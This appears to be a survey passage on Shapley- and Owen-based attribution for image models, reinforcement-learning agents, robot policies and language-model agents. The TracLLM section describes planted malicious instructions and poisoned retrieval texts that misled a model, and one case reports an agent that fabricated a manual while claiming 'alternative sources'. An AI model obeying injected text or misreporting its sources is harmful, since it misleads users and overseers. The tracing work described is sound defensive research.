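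Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the tree from the image itself. Initially every pixel is its own region. The method repeatedly merges the two neighboring regions with the smallest value of

$$(\text{color range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region. This favors regions of uniform color and compact shape, and the area term keeps the tree from becoming lopsided. When one region covers the whole image, the explainer works back down the tree and splits the regions that score highest. In a test on 100 photographs, leaving out the color term reduced the best overlap between the explanation and the object by 24 percent, while leaving out the perimeter reduced it by 4 percent.

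Rashid and colleagues compared this tree with SHAP's rectangles at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. They also tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding fixed image regions, and several gradient-based methods. Their datasets were ImageNet-S50 (photographs with outlined objects), MS-COCO (everyday scenes), CelebA (faces) and MVTec (photographs of intact and damaged hazelnuts). The models included image classifiers, an object detector and a defect detector.

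ShapBPT did best overall, both on overlap with the outlined object and on tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores. It beat most of the other methods with only 100 evaluations. With a standard classifier on ImageNet-S50, however, SHAP's rectangles did slightly better when pixels were added, and the gradient-based method Grad-CAM matched ShapBPT's overlap with the object.

Overlap with an object is weak evidence about a classifier, because the classifier may rely on the background or on a small part of the object. Rashid and colleagues therefore added an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. This model has no interactions, so with an unlimited budget every tree would give the same, correct scores. Any difference between trees comes from how quickly they isolate the object. ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget in the comparison,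 and the rectangles needed a much larger budget for similar results.

For real networks, different trees can give different exact scores, so a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate. Rashid and colleagues report running times in charts, not tables. At the same budget, both trees need the same number of model evaluations, and ShapBPT also has to build its tree, so it can save time only by using a smaller budget.

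In a user study, 20 graduate students ranked four explanations for each of four images. ShapBPT came first in 51 percent of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33 percent, LIME in 10 percent and SHAP's rectangles in 6 percent. Only the difference between ShapBPT and the rectangles was significant at the 5 percent level. The students said they liked the crisp maps, but their preference isn't evidence that the maps describe the network correctly.

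### Does a segmentation have to be consistent?

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the tree should have a consistency property called the positive T-property. If the model recognizes a category in a region, it should also recognize that category in every larger region that contains it. A tree violates this property if, for example, the model recognizes a dog in a rectangle around its face but not in a larger rectangle that adds background clutter. The Owen formula still works for such a tree, but an explainer with limited compute might discard the larger rectangle and never find the face.

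Zhou and colleagues show that rectangles cannot guarantee the property. They say the same of SLIC, a common method that groups pixels by color and position, but give no separate proof. Their method, O-Shap, finds small regions by edge detection, then merges neighboring regions if the model gives similar outputs when it receives each one alone.

The proof that O-Shap has the property assumes that the output for a merged region is the average of the outputs for its parts. A neural network doesn't have to behave this way, since two regions that each look like a dog might not look like one when combined. The merging also continues until one region covers the whole image, so it may eventually have to join regions with very different outputs.

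Another of their theoretical claims is wrong as stated. They list four properties that supposedly only the Owen value has, including that all members of a group get zero if the group never changes the output when added to other groups. The robot's Camera group never changes the output in this way, yet its members have Owen values of 2 and −2. Dividing each grouped score equally among the group's members would satisfy all four properties.

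The experiments used brain scans, three collections of photographs, CelebA and tabular census data. The most detailed comparison is for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet-S50. The table below compares O-Shap with SHAP and h-SHAP, an earlier method that also uses a hierarchy of regions.

| | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Share of the score on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
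| Agreement with the object's bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap overlapped best with the outline, but SHAP and h-SHAP did better on bounding boxes, and h-SHAP was about five times as fast. O-Shap's running time rose only from 2.36 seconds with ResNet-18 to 2.55 with the larger ResNet-101, while SHAP's rose from 2.00 to 4.11. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, O-Shap took 3.19 seconds and SHAP took 4.19.

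The comparison leaves out Owen values computed with rectangles or SLIC regions, so these numbers do not test Zhou and colleagues' main argument. The evidence against those segmentations consists of heatmaps for six images. A fair test would keep the Owen calculation and the budget fixed and change only the tree, as Rashid and colleagues did when they compared ShapBPT with rectangles.

### Sampling when there are many groups

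Without a nested tree, computing exact Owen values quickly becomes impractical. For 50 features in five groups of ten, it requires evaluating at most 81,920 sets of features, compared with about $10^{15}$ for ordinary Shapley values. But *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 200 features in 30 groups, where the groups alone can form about a billion combinations.

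Their solution is to sample. To estimate the Owen value of a feature $i$, they repeat these steps $K$ times:

1. Draw a record from the background data, which supplies values for the absent features.
2. Draw a random order of the groups, and make available every group that comes before the group of $i$.
3. Draw a random order of the members of that group, and make available every member that comes before $i$.
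4. Run the model with and without the actual value of $i$, and note the difference.

The estimate is the average difference. Each sample uses a single record drawn from the background dataset, so $K$ samples need only $2K$ runs of the model. The more obvious method, averaging over the whole dataset for every sampled set of features, would need more runs.

Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average and that its typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, provided the model's outputs have finite variance on the mixed inputs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. For the robot's $p$, each sample is 6 with probability 1/6 and otherwise 0, so the standard deviation is about 2.2. The true score is 1, and the typical error is about 0.22 after 100 samples and 0.022 after 10,000.

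They checked the rate on simulated data, with 512 to 16,384 samples and 50 repetitions of each estimate. For a model with six features in three groups, the error fell as predicted. In a second experiment, they increased the number of features from 6 to 18. The absolute error hardly changed, but the error relative to the score rose slightly, because the same output was spread over more features.

In both experiments, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues compared the estimates with exact scores for the same 100 background records, so the comparison measures only the error from sampling orders and records. If those 100 records poorly represent the situations a model encounters, the scores will have an additional error that drawing more samples from the same records cannot remove.

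## Object saliency for agents that act from images

An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels, but people want to know how objects on the screen, such as the ball or the enemies, affect its behavior. In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) proposed erasing an object from the image and taking the change in the agent's output as the object's saliency. This is a leave-one-group-out score, with detected objects as the groups and the background color as the baseline.

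### Erasing one object at a time

Li and colleagues studied Atari agents that take the action with the highest action value $Q(s,a)$, the estimated return of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Scoring the objects on a screen takes four steps:

1. Find the objects by template matching. Someone prepares a small picture of each type of object, and a program slides it across the screen and marks every place where it fits closely.
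2. Paint one object over with the background color, which gives an altered state $s_o$.
3. Run the network on both images and compute $w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$ for the action the agent chose.
4. Restore the object and repeat with the next one.

Li and colleagues count $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects, but $k+1$ are enough because the unaltered image needs to be run only once. For 20 objects, that means 21 runs, while exact Shapley values with the objects as players would need more than a million.

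A positive score means the agent's predicted return is higher with the object on the screen than without it, and a negative score means it is lower. Li and colleagues call objects with positive scores good and those with negative scores bad. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pills and avoids ghosts, we would expect pills to have positive scores and nearby ghosts to have negative ones.

The sign of an object's score does not show whether the object favors the chosen action. Suppose a ghost is on the left, and the action values are 8 for moving right and 2 for moving left. Without the ghost, both would be 10. The ghost's score for moving right is 8 − 10 = −2, although the ghost is the only reason to prefer that direction. Its role becomes clear when the two actions are compared, because erasing the ghost reduces the lead of "right" over "left" from 6 to 0. Saulières describes a later method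 by Puri and colleagues (2020) that includes this comparison in the score, measuring how much more the change in the image lowers the value of the chosen action than the values of the others.

To illustrate their maps, Li and colleagues compared two Ms. Pac-Man agents on 1,000 screens from a human player's game. One agent received only the screen, and the other also received layers marking where each type of object was. The agents chose the same action on 98 percent of the screens. On one screen where they disagreed, a ghost was just to the left of Ms. Pac-Man. The agent without the object layers moved left, and its map highlighted a pill beyond the ghost but not the ghost. The other agent moved right, and its map highlighted the ghost.

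On another screen, Ms. Pac-Man was near the right edge, next to a passage that leads to the left edge. The agent with the extra layers moved right, and its map highlighted pills at the left edge. Li and colleagues infer that this agent had learned how the passage works. These interpretations are plausible, but they cover only three of about 20 disagreements, and nobody tested them by moving the ghost or closing the passage.

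### What the method misses

An object the detector misses gets no score, so a reader of the map can't distinguish it from an object that has no influence. Li and colleagues checked template matching on 100 labeled images from each of five games. It produced no false positives, but it missed 4 to 12 percent of the objects, depending on the game. It also can't find types of objects that have no template.

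Object saliency does not score the relations between objects. If an agent acts on the distance between a ball and a paddle, erasing either one removes the distance, so both objects may score highly, but their scores don't show that the distance mattered. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that compute such relations explicitly and choose actions with a decision tree. In a skiing game, one of these agents steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. An object saliency map could highlight the skier and the flag but could not express this rule.

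Erasing an object also removes all its properties. Li and colleagues' agents receive the last four frames, from which a network can compute how fast an object is moving. An object's score therefore combines the effects of its position, speed and color, and these cannot be separated using the score alone.

The background gets no score either, because the method never changes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the background can matter a great deal. In Riverraid, a game in which the player flies along a river, agents that received the full screen and agents that received only the objects both scored about 8,000 points. When the river took a different course, the full-screen agents still scored about 6,700, but the objects-only agents scored 2,700 to 2,900. The full-screen agents evidently got useful information from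 the riverbanks, which object scores would not have recorded.

### Turning a saliency map into a prediction

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, investigated whether saliency maps support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. They surveyed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of these used maps as evidence about agents, making 46 claims in total. All 46 claims treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behavior. Only three of the claims were accompanied by any further experiment.

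Two of those three claims were about object maps. One set of maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorizing positions, so the researchers added a pill next to a route the agent had learned in training. The agent went past without eating it. The other claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no experiment could refute this, because it is unclear what misunderstanding would mean for a network.

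They recommend stating every claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behavior. One can then change the game and check whether the saliency changes as the claim predicts. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Change | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Adding noise to the image |
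| Semantics-preserving | The state of the game, but not the concept of interest | Mirroring the screen |
| Fat-hand | The state of the game and, unintentionally, the concept | Moving the player somewhere else |

Most saliency methods distort the image, which may create a screen that could never appear in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game itself with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. They trained agents for two games and made three kinds of saliency maps: object maps, maps from blurring small regions, and maps from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

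In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The maps highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which fits the popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball through it to reach the top layers. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel's saliency decreased, and when they shifted them to the right, it increased. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern, and neither did mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together.

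They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, so it is not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. However, they measured the saliency and not the path of the ball, so the agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them.

Amidar is a maze game in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Since the game is deterministic, one hypothesis was that the agent used the score to keep track of its place on a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed number, in four ways:

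- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They kept it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early. The object saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, so saliency accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in reward in every case. The agent played differently when only the displayed score changed, so the saliency map correctly marked the score as important. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm.

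The third test examined whether enemies in Amidar are more salient when they are close to the player, as they seemed to be. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its object saliency ranged from −0.28 to 0.12. (This range treats one printed value, −0.298, as −0.0298, because only the smaller value fits the reported significance.) When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

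The maps made by blurring supported the original impression somewhat better. All five enemies tended to have higher saliency when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32, but moving the enemies had no consistent effect on these maps either. These results do not show that the agent ignored enemies, since a distant enemy that blocks the route can matter more than a close one.

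A high saliency score shows that the network's output depends on the pixels that make up the object, but not that the network has the human concept of the object. Someone who understands tunnels recognizes one anywhere in the wall, and someone who understands a game's score knows that it counts points. The Amidar agent may use the same digits only to track time. Testing for the concept requires changing the pixels while keeping the concept the same, as Atrey and colleagues did with the tunnel, and checking whether the agent still responds the same way. They recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses but not to confirm them.

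### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players use paddles to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of one of their Pong agents and found that the agent moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

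*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had raised a similar suspicion. It compared agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball with agents trained against one that tracked it only part of the time. The first group did better, but apparently by using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. The paper described these agents as unsuitable for games against people.

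Delfosse and colleagues tested the idea by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Their decision-tree agents and ordinary neural networks that play from the screen both dropped to the level of random play. Maps of the neural networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but the agent was using that paddle to locate the ball. A reader would probably assume instead that the agent was watching its opponent.

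An invisible opponent is also unfamiliar to the network, which alone could explain some of the drop. A second variant avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is. Blüml and colleagues found that full-screen agents that scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong averaged about −4 in this variant.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects that the agent receives. The resulting agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent.

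### Training on objects alone

The masks of Blüml and colleagues restrict what an agent can use but don't show what it does use, so they are not an attribution method. Before each image reaches the network, a program blanks out everything outside the boxes around detected objects. Other versions of the mask also hide the objects' appearance. With every version, the agent cannot react to the current background, so object scores cover everything in the scene that it can see. The agent can still learn a fixed background indirectly, as the Riverraid agents did when they learned the river's usual course by playing.

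The table shows average scores in Pong, where 21 is the best possible result and −21 the worst.

| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects on a blank background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes colored by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
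| A separate layer for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| A list of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All these agents could detect the opponent's paddle during training, but the ones with masks relied on it much less. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the image-processing network favors relations between nearby objects, such as the ball and the agent's own paddle when the ball bounces off it. A network that receives a list of numbers has no such preference. The agents that received a list failed completely in both variants, so dividing an observation into named objects in advance does not stop an agent from using the wrong one.

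The masks made agents more robust to changes in color, but less so to changes in the game's rules. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, changing how the cars behave caused a large drop in performance.

### How attention to objects changes during training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measure how much an agent relies on each object as it learns. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backward from layer to layer and divides it among the pixels. They add up the values assigned to each object's pixels to get the object's share, which they call attention, and average it over a fixed set of 50 screens. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the shares during training comes from the network.

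This score is a sum over pixels, so it can favor large objects, as a summed Shapley value can. Beylier and colleagues try to limit such problems by comparing agents on the same screens and by repeating their main results with three other saliency methods.

They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. At first, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before their play improved noticeably. Later, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values from a store of past experience, gave about 60 percent of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

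If these numbers reflect what the agents use, changing the color of the bricks should harm the first two groups more. Beylier and colleagues found that the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any group. This test is better evidence than a map alone because the prediction could have failed. Still, the algorithms differ in other ways, and recoloring the bricks tests only whether an agent depends on their look, not whether it tracks which ones are left.

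A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the reward, and the agents attended mostly to that ball. In another, the agents also earned a reward for hitting the second ball, and they attended more to the second one. Beylier and colleagues then ran trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents usually went for the ball they had attended to more, even after the two balls swapped colors. Agents from the first variant sometimes chose the second ball, which did not affect their reward, and they had also attended to it somewhat.

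The method needs screens on which every object is present and none overlap. Someone also has to define the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues warn that the choice of objects can bias the analysis and hide relations such as distances and speeds.

### Do object maps help people?

Few researchers have checked whether such explanations help people. Of the 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning in Saulières's survey, 55 include a user study. One of these, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson et al., 2020), tested object saliency maps.

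Anderson and colleagues compared the object maps with reward decomposition. The maps show only which objects affect the total return an agent expects from an action, while reward decomposition splits that return into types of reward to show what the agent expects to gain or lose. Some participants received one explanation, some received both, and a control group saw only the effect of each action and the score. According to Saulières, participants understood the agent better when their explanation included reward decomposition, although it may have overloaded some of them.

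### Objects in robot policies

Researchers now apply similar tests to vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. *VLA-Trace* (2026) hides one region of the image at a time while a simulated robot attempts a task, and measures how often the robot succeeds. The regions are the target object, the gripper, the rest of the robot's body and the background. Treating the background as a separate region addresses one of the limitations of object saliency.

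An action value only predicts the outcome, which can be measured directly as success over a whole attempt. Kim and Park grouped inputs by type rather than by object. They found that letting the robot carry out its altered actions identified the information it needed more faithfully than measuring how much single actions changed.

Hiding a large part of an image may disrupt a policy, whatever that part contains. *See like a Robot* (2026) controls for this in a policy that receives pointmaps, images in which each pixel holds the coordinates of a point in space. Hiding the target object and the robot lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. The experimenters also moved the same mask to an irrelevant place, or hid an equal number of scattered pixels. The robot still succeeded in 51.5 percent of attempts with the moved mask and 52.5 percent with the scattered pixels, so the size of the mask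 alone does not explain the drop. The original object saliency method has no such control, although erasing a large object changes many more pixels than erasing a small one.

*GRAF-VLA* (2026) uses gradients to track what influences a robot policy during a task. In one set of tasks, the highlighted area in the main camera image starts on the basket and the objects the robot might pick up, then follows the gripper and the chosen object. In the wrist camera image, it narrows to the target as the arm approaches and becomes weak and diffuse when the robot places the object in the basket.

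Some of the relevance falls on plain patches of the image that seem to contain nothing useful. *GRAF-VLA* attributes this to the known tendency of vision transformers, the networks that process the images, to store information about the whole scene in such patches. The patches matter to the policy because of this stored information, not because of what they depict. Adding up the relevance inside each object's outline would therefore credit the background with information that may have come from the objects. Hiding a plain patch could also harm the policy's performance even if nothing in that part of the scene is relevant to the task.

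## Attribution over the context of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on text that is already divided into messages. Qian and colleagues split an agent's history into components, such as memories and tool results. These components and the sentences inside them are the usual groups for attribution. The components depend on each other. A thought may repeat what a memory contained, and a tool result exists only because the agent called the tool.

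### Revealing the history one step at a time

Qian and colleagues score a recorded history in two stages. They start by showing the model only the first component of the history, then the first two, and so on. Each time, they compute the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took. If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the components that came before the action, then

$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1},$$

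and the gain $g_i$ is the score of component $i$. A gain of 2.3 means that the component made the action ten times as probable. The method needs only one model evaluation per component.

In the second stage, they score the sentences inside the components with the highest gains. Let $H$ be the history up to and including such a component, and $s$ one of its sentences. Two quantities measure whether the sentence is necessary and whether it is sufficient:

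$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus s),$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid H).$$

The sentence's score is the sum of the two. The full-history term cancels, so the score compares the action's probability given only this sentence with its probability given everything else.

Adding Drop and Hold can identify causes that either score alone misses. Consider a history that raises the log-probability of an action by 6. If either of two sentences is enough to produce this effect, Drop is 0 for every sentence, but Hold is 0 for those two and −6 for the irrelevant ones. If the action requires both sentences, Hold is −6 for every sentence, but Drop is 6 for those two and 0 for the rest. In both cases, the sum is 0 for the relevant sentences and −6 for the irrelevant ones. The sum fails when the two situations mix, as when the action requires one sentence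 and either of two copies of another. Each copy then has a sum of −6, the same as irrelevant text.

### Eight trajectories

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories generated by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 that also computed the scores. They designed seven of the cases and took one from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Three cases depend mainly on memory and five on tools. The agent behaves properly in four of the eight and questionably in the rest.

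One of the eight cases follows the same pattern as the illustrative example of an agent that issued a refund because of a remembered success. A financial assistant has instructions to be extremely frugal. A user ignores its advice, buys an expensive laptop and later reports having earned $800 with it. When the user asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommends buying it. The user's report about the laptop got the highest component score, and the sentence about the $800 got the highest sentence score.

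In another case, an agent searched for a report, failed to find it, and wrote a training manual that it said came from "alternative sources". The highest-scoring component was the user's request, which had described the report's findings. This result is useful because it contradicts the agent's claim about its sources.

To compare sentence-level methods, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have led to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The table shows how often each method ranked a correct sentence first or in the top three. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of many random deletions.

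| Method | Correct sentence first | Correct sentence in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 94% | 100% |
| Leave one sentence out | 81% | 94% |
| ContextCite | 81% | 94% |

The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests that the test covered 16 components and that Drop plus Hold won by two components. The test measures agreement with what people expected, and it covers only sentences within components that the first stage selected.

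### Why a single order distorts the credit

The first stage adds the components only in the order they occurred, while a Shapley value would average over all orders. The table shows the difference this makes when two messages together add 6 to the log-probability of a refund.

| | Gain of earlier message | Gain of later message | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund requires both messages | 0 | 6 | 3 |
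| Either message is enough | 6 | 0 | 3 |

If the agent refunds a customer only because it has both the store's policy covering damaged goods and the customer's report of damage, all the credit goes to whichever message came second. If either of two memories would be enough on its own to produce the agent's action, all the credit goes to the first.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, describe the general family to which such scores belong. They give every order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$, with the weights adding up to 1, and define

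$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{players up to and including } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\bigr].$$

Weighting all orders equally gives the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on one order gives the gains of Qian and colleagues. Every choice of weights preserves efficiency, linearity and the null-player property, but unequal weights generally violate symmetry.

Frye and colleagues consider this acceptable when one input causes another. If both carry the same information, one may want to credit the cause rather than the effect. They trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value, but it scored highest of all the features when age, sex, native country and race had to come before features they can influence, such as occupation and working hours.

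The same argument supports chronological order when an agent's thought merely repeats a memory, because the memory then gets the credit. It doesn't apply to the damaged-goods example, since the store's policy did not cause the customer's complaint. One could instead average over all orders in which each component comes after the components it was derived from. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) favors asymmetric scores when the temporal order is clear, but warns that symmetric ones are much less sensitive to errors in the assumed causal model.

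Cutting the history short can also give a later component a high score just because it completes the preliminary steps. For example, an agent would normally look up the order right after a customer's first message, so an immediate refund is improbable whatever the message contains.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tested the chronological gains on a larger scale, using 1,041 questions about the actions of GPT-4.1 agents. Each question had one annotated source in the agent's history. Outsiders cannot compute the necessary scores inside GPT-4.1, so the researchers ran the transcripts through three small open-weight models instead.

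| Model reading the transcript | Source ranked first: chronological gain | Source ranked first: leave one out | Source in top three: chronological gain | Source in top three: leave one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 45% | 57% | 62% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 0.1% | 32% | 42% | 51% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 7% | 34% | 51% | 52% |

With Granite, the source was often in the top three but almost never first. These models are much smaller than the one Qian and colleagues used, and neither method took the question into account. Still, the results suggest that chronological gains are better for making a shortlist than for identifying one decisive component.

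### Evidence that works only in combination

When the context consists of hundreds of retrieved passages, even estimating Shapley values takes many model runs. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search for the passages responsible for an output. In its example of joint evidence, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither supports the answer "Alice" by itself, so a method that tests each passage alone will miss both.

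To find $K$ responsible passages, TracLLM takes these steps:

1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups of neighboring passages.
2. Estimate the Shapley value of each group.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half, and repeat from step 2 until every group is a single passage.

For a fixed $K$, the number of model runs grows logarithmically with the number of passages. But the search can discard a passage responsible for the output if its neighbor pushes the output in the opposite direction, because their group may then score close to zero.

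The passage about Bob and Charlie raises the probability of the answer only if the passage about Alice and Bob is already there, so averaging over all orders of adding the passages dilutes its score. TracLLM, the method from Wang and colleagues, therefore averages only the largest 20 percent of the increases. This makes joint evidence easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

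Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage if the output appears exactly when all of those passages are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. The proof requires $K$ to be at least the number of responsible passages, and it does not cover mixed cases, such as an answer that needs one fact and either of two copies of another.

In their main experiments, planted text caused Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give wrong answers. In one set, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long document. In the other, they added five false texts to a database from which the model retrieved 50 passages. The table shows the share of reported passages that were malicious, and the time per case, for one dataset of each kind.

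| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | False texts (NQ) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 | 87% | 2 |
| Leave one passage out | 17% | 192 | 24% | 33 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68% | 456 | 82% | 152 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 89% | 144 |

Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM on the planted instructions and took about a hundredth of the time. It succeeded because each copy of the instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself, which is also why leaving out one passage at a time failed. These experiments show that TracLLM can handle redundant causes, but they hardly test it on evidence like the two facts about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

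### Information that the agent has already restated

Agents summarize what they read and then act on their own summaries. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depends on the customer's health, mentioned five turns earlier, and on an insurance entry in a much older tool result. The agent had combined the two in an intermediate message. A single pass of attribution gave the highest score to a recent tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance.

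Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. Their method, Tokengeist, addresses it by applying attribution repeatedly. It selects up to three earlier turns that best explain the promise, then explains each of those turns in the same way until it reaches messages from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that produced that result.

In tests on 685 conversations with four open-weight models, the share of original sources found rose from between 11 and 38 percent to between 82 and 94 percent. Reporting more turns makes it easier to include the right ones, but a measure that also penalizes wrong links still improved by 23 to 44 percentage points with the two best scoring methods. Other language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked only samples of them.

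A version of Tokengeist that compared only the meaning of texts, without using any model's internal signals, also found far more sources than a single pass did. Similarity between texts can therefore help considerably in tracing where information came from. *LMLineage* (2026) relies entirely on similarity, matching each output sentence to similar input passages without rerunning the agent's model. But a model might have written the same sentence without the matching passage, so similarity does not establish that the passage influenced the output.

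The right source also depends on which aspect of an action someone wants to explain. Liu and colleagues point out that when an agent cancels a flight reservation, the decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. Their method therefore contrasts the action with an alternative that lacks the aspect being asked about, such as proceeding without that reservation number, and measures how sensitive the preference between the two is to each part of the history.

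A system that combines three small models in this way named the correct source for 64.5 percent of the questions, compared with 60.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the transcript and the question directly. For questions about where a particular value came from, however, Claude was correct 68 percent of the time and the small models 37 percent.

In a separate test with an open-weight agent, some models agreed with the agent's choices less than the agent's own model did, yet identified sources better. This suggests that the benchmark does not measure what the agent's model used. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe their traces as accounts of visible evidence, not of the model's internal computation.

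### Running the agent again

The methods described so far explain a recorded action without letting the agent choose another. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead resamples one of the agent's decisions and lets the agent continue from there. Repeating this many times shows how the probability of a bad outcome changes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys several related methods, which delete or replace an event and then rerun the rest of the trajectory.

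Resampling an early decision also resamples all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can appear important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still measurably changes the outcome. When a failure requires several steps together, this rule selects only the last of them, which is the same weakness that using a single order has.

To divide blame for a failure among an agent's decisions, Shah also estimates their Shapley values. In one synthetic test, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the test's stated total implies that each does so 30 percent of the time when redrawn. Keeping both recorded mistakes raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 1, so the two Shapley values should sum to 0.91. Redrawing from the first step lowers the probability by 0.91 and redrawing from the second lowers it by 0.7, and these effects sum to 1.61, far more than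 the total to be divided. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each. Shah validated the method only on such synthetic cases, and rerunning a real agent could repeat side effects such as payments.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the available tools as the players. The value of a set of tools is the similarity between the agent's response with only those tools and its response with all of them, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two responses' meanings. AgentSHAP always tests removing each tool on its own and samples some of the other combinations. With eight tools, Horovicz used about 130 runs instead of 256.

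The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools:

- Three repetitions on nine prompts gave very similar scores, with an average cosine similarity of 0.945 between the sets of scores.
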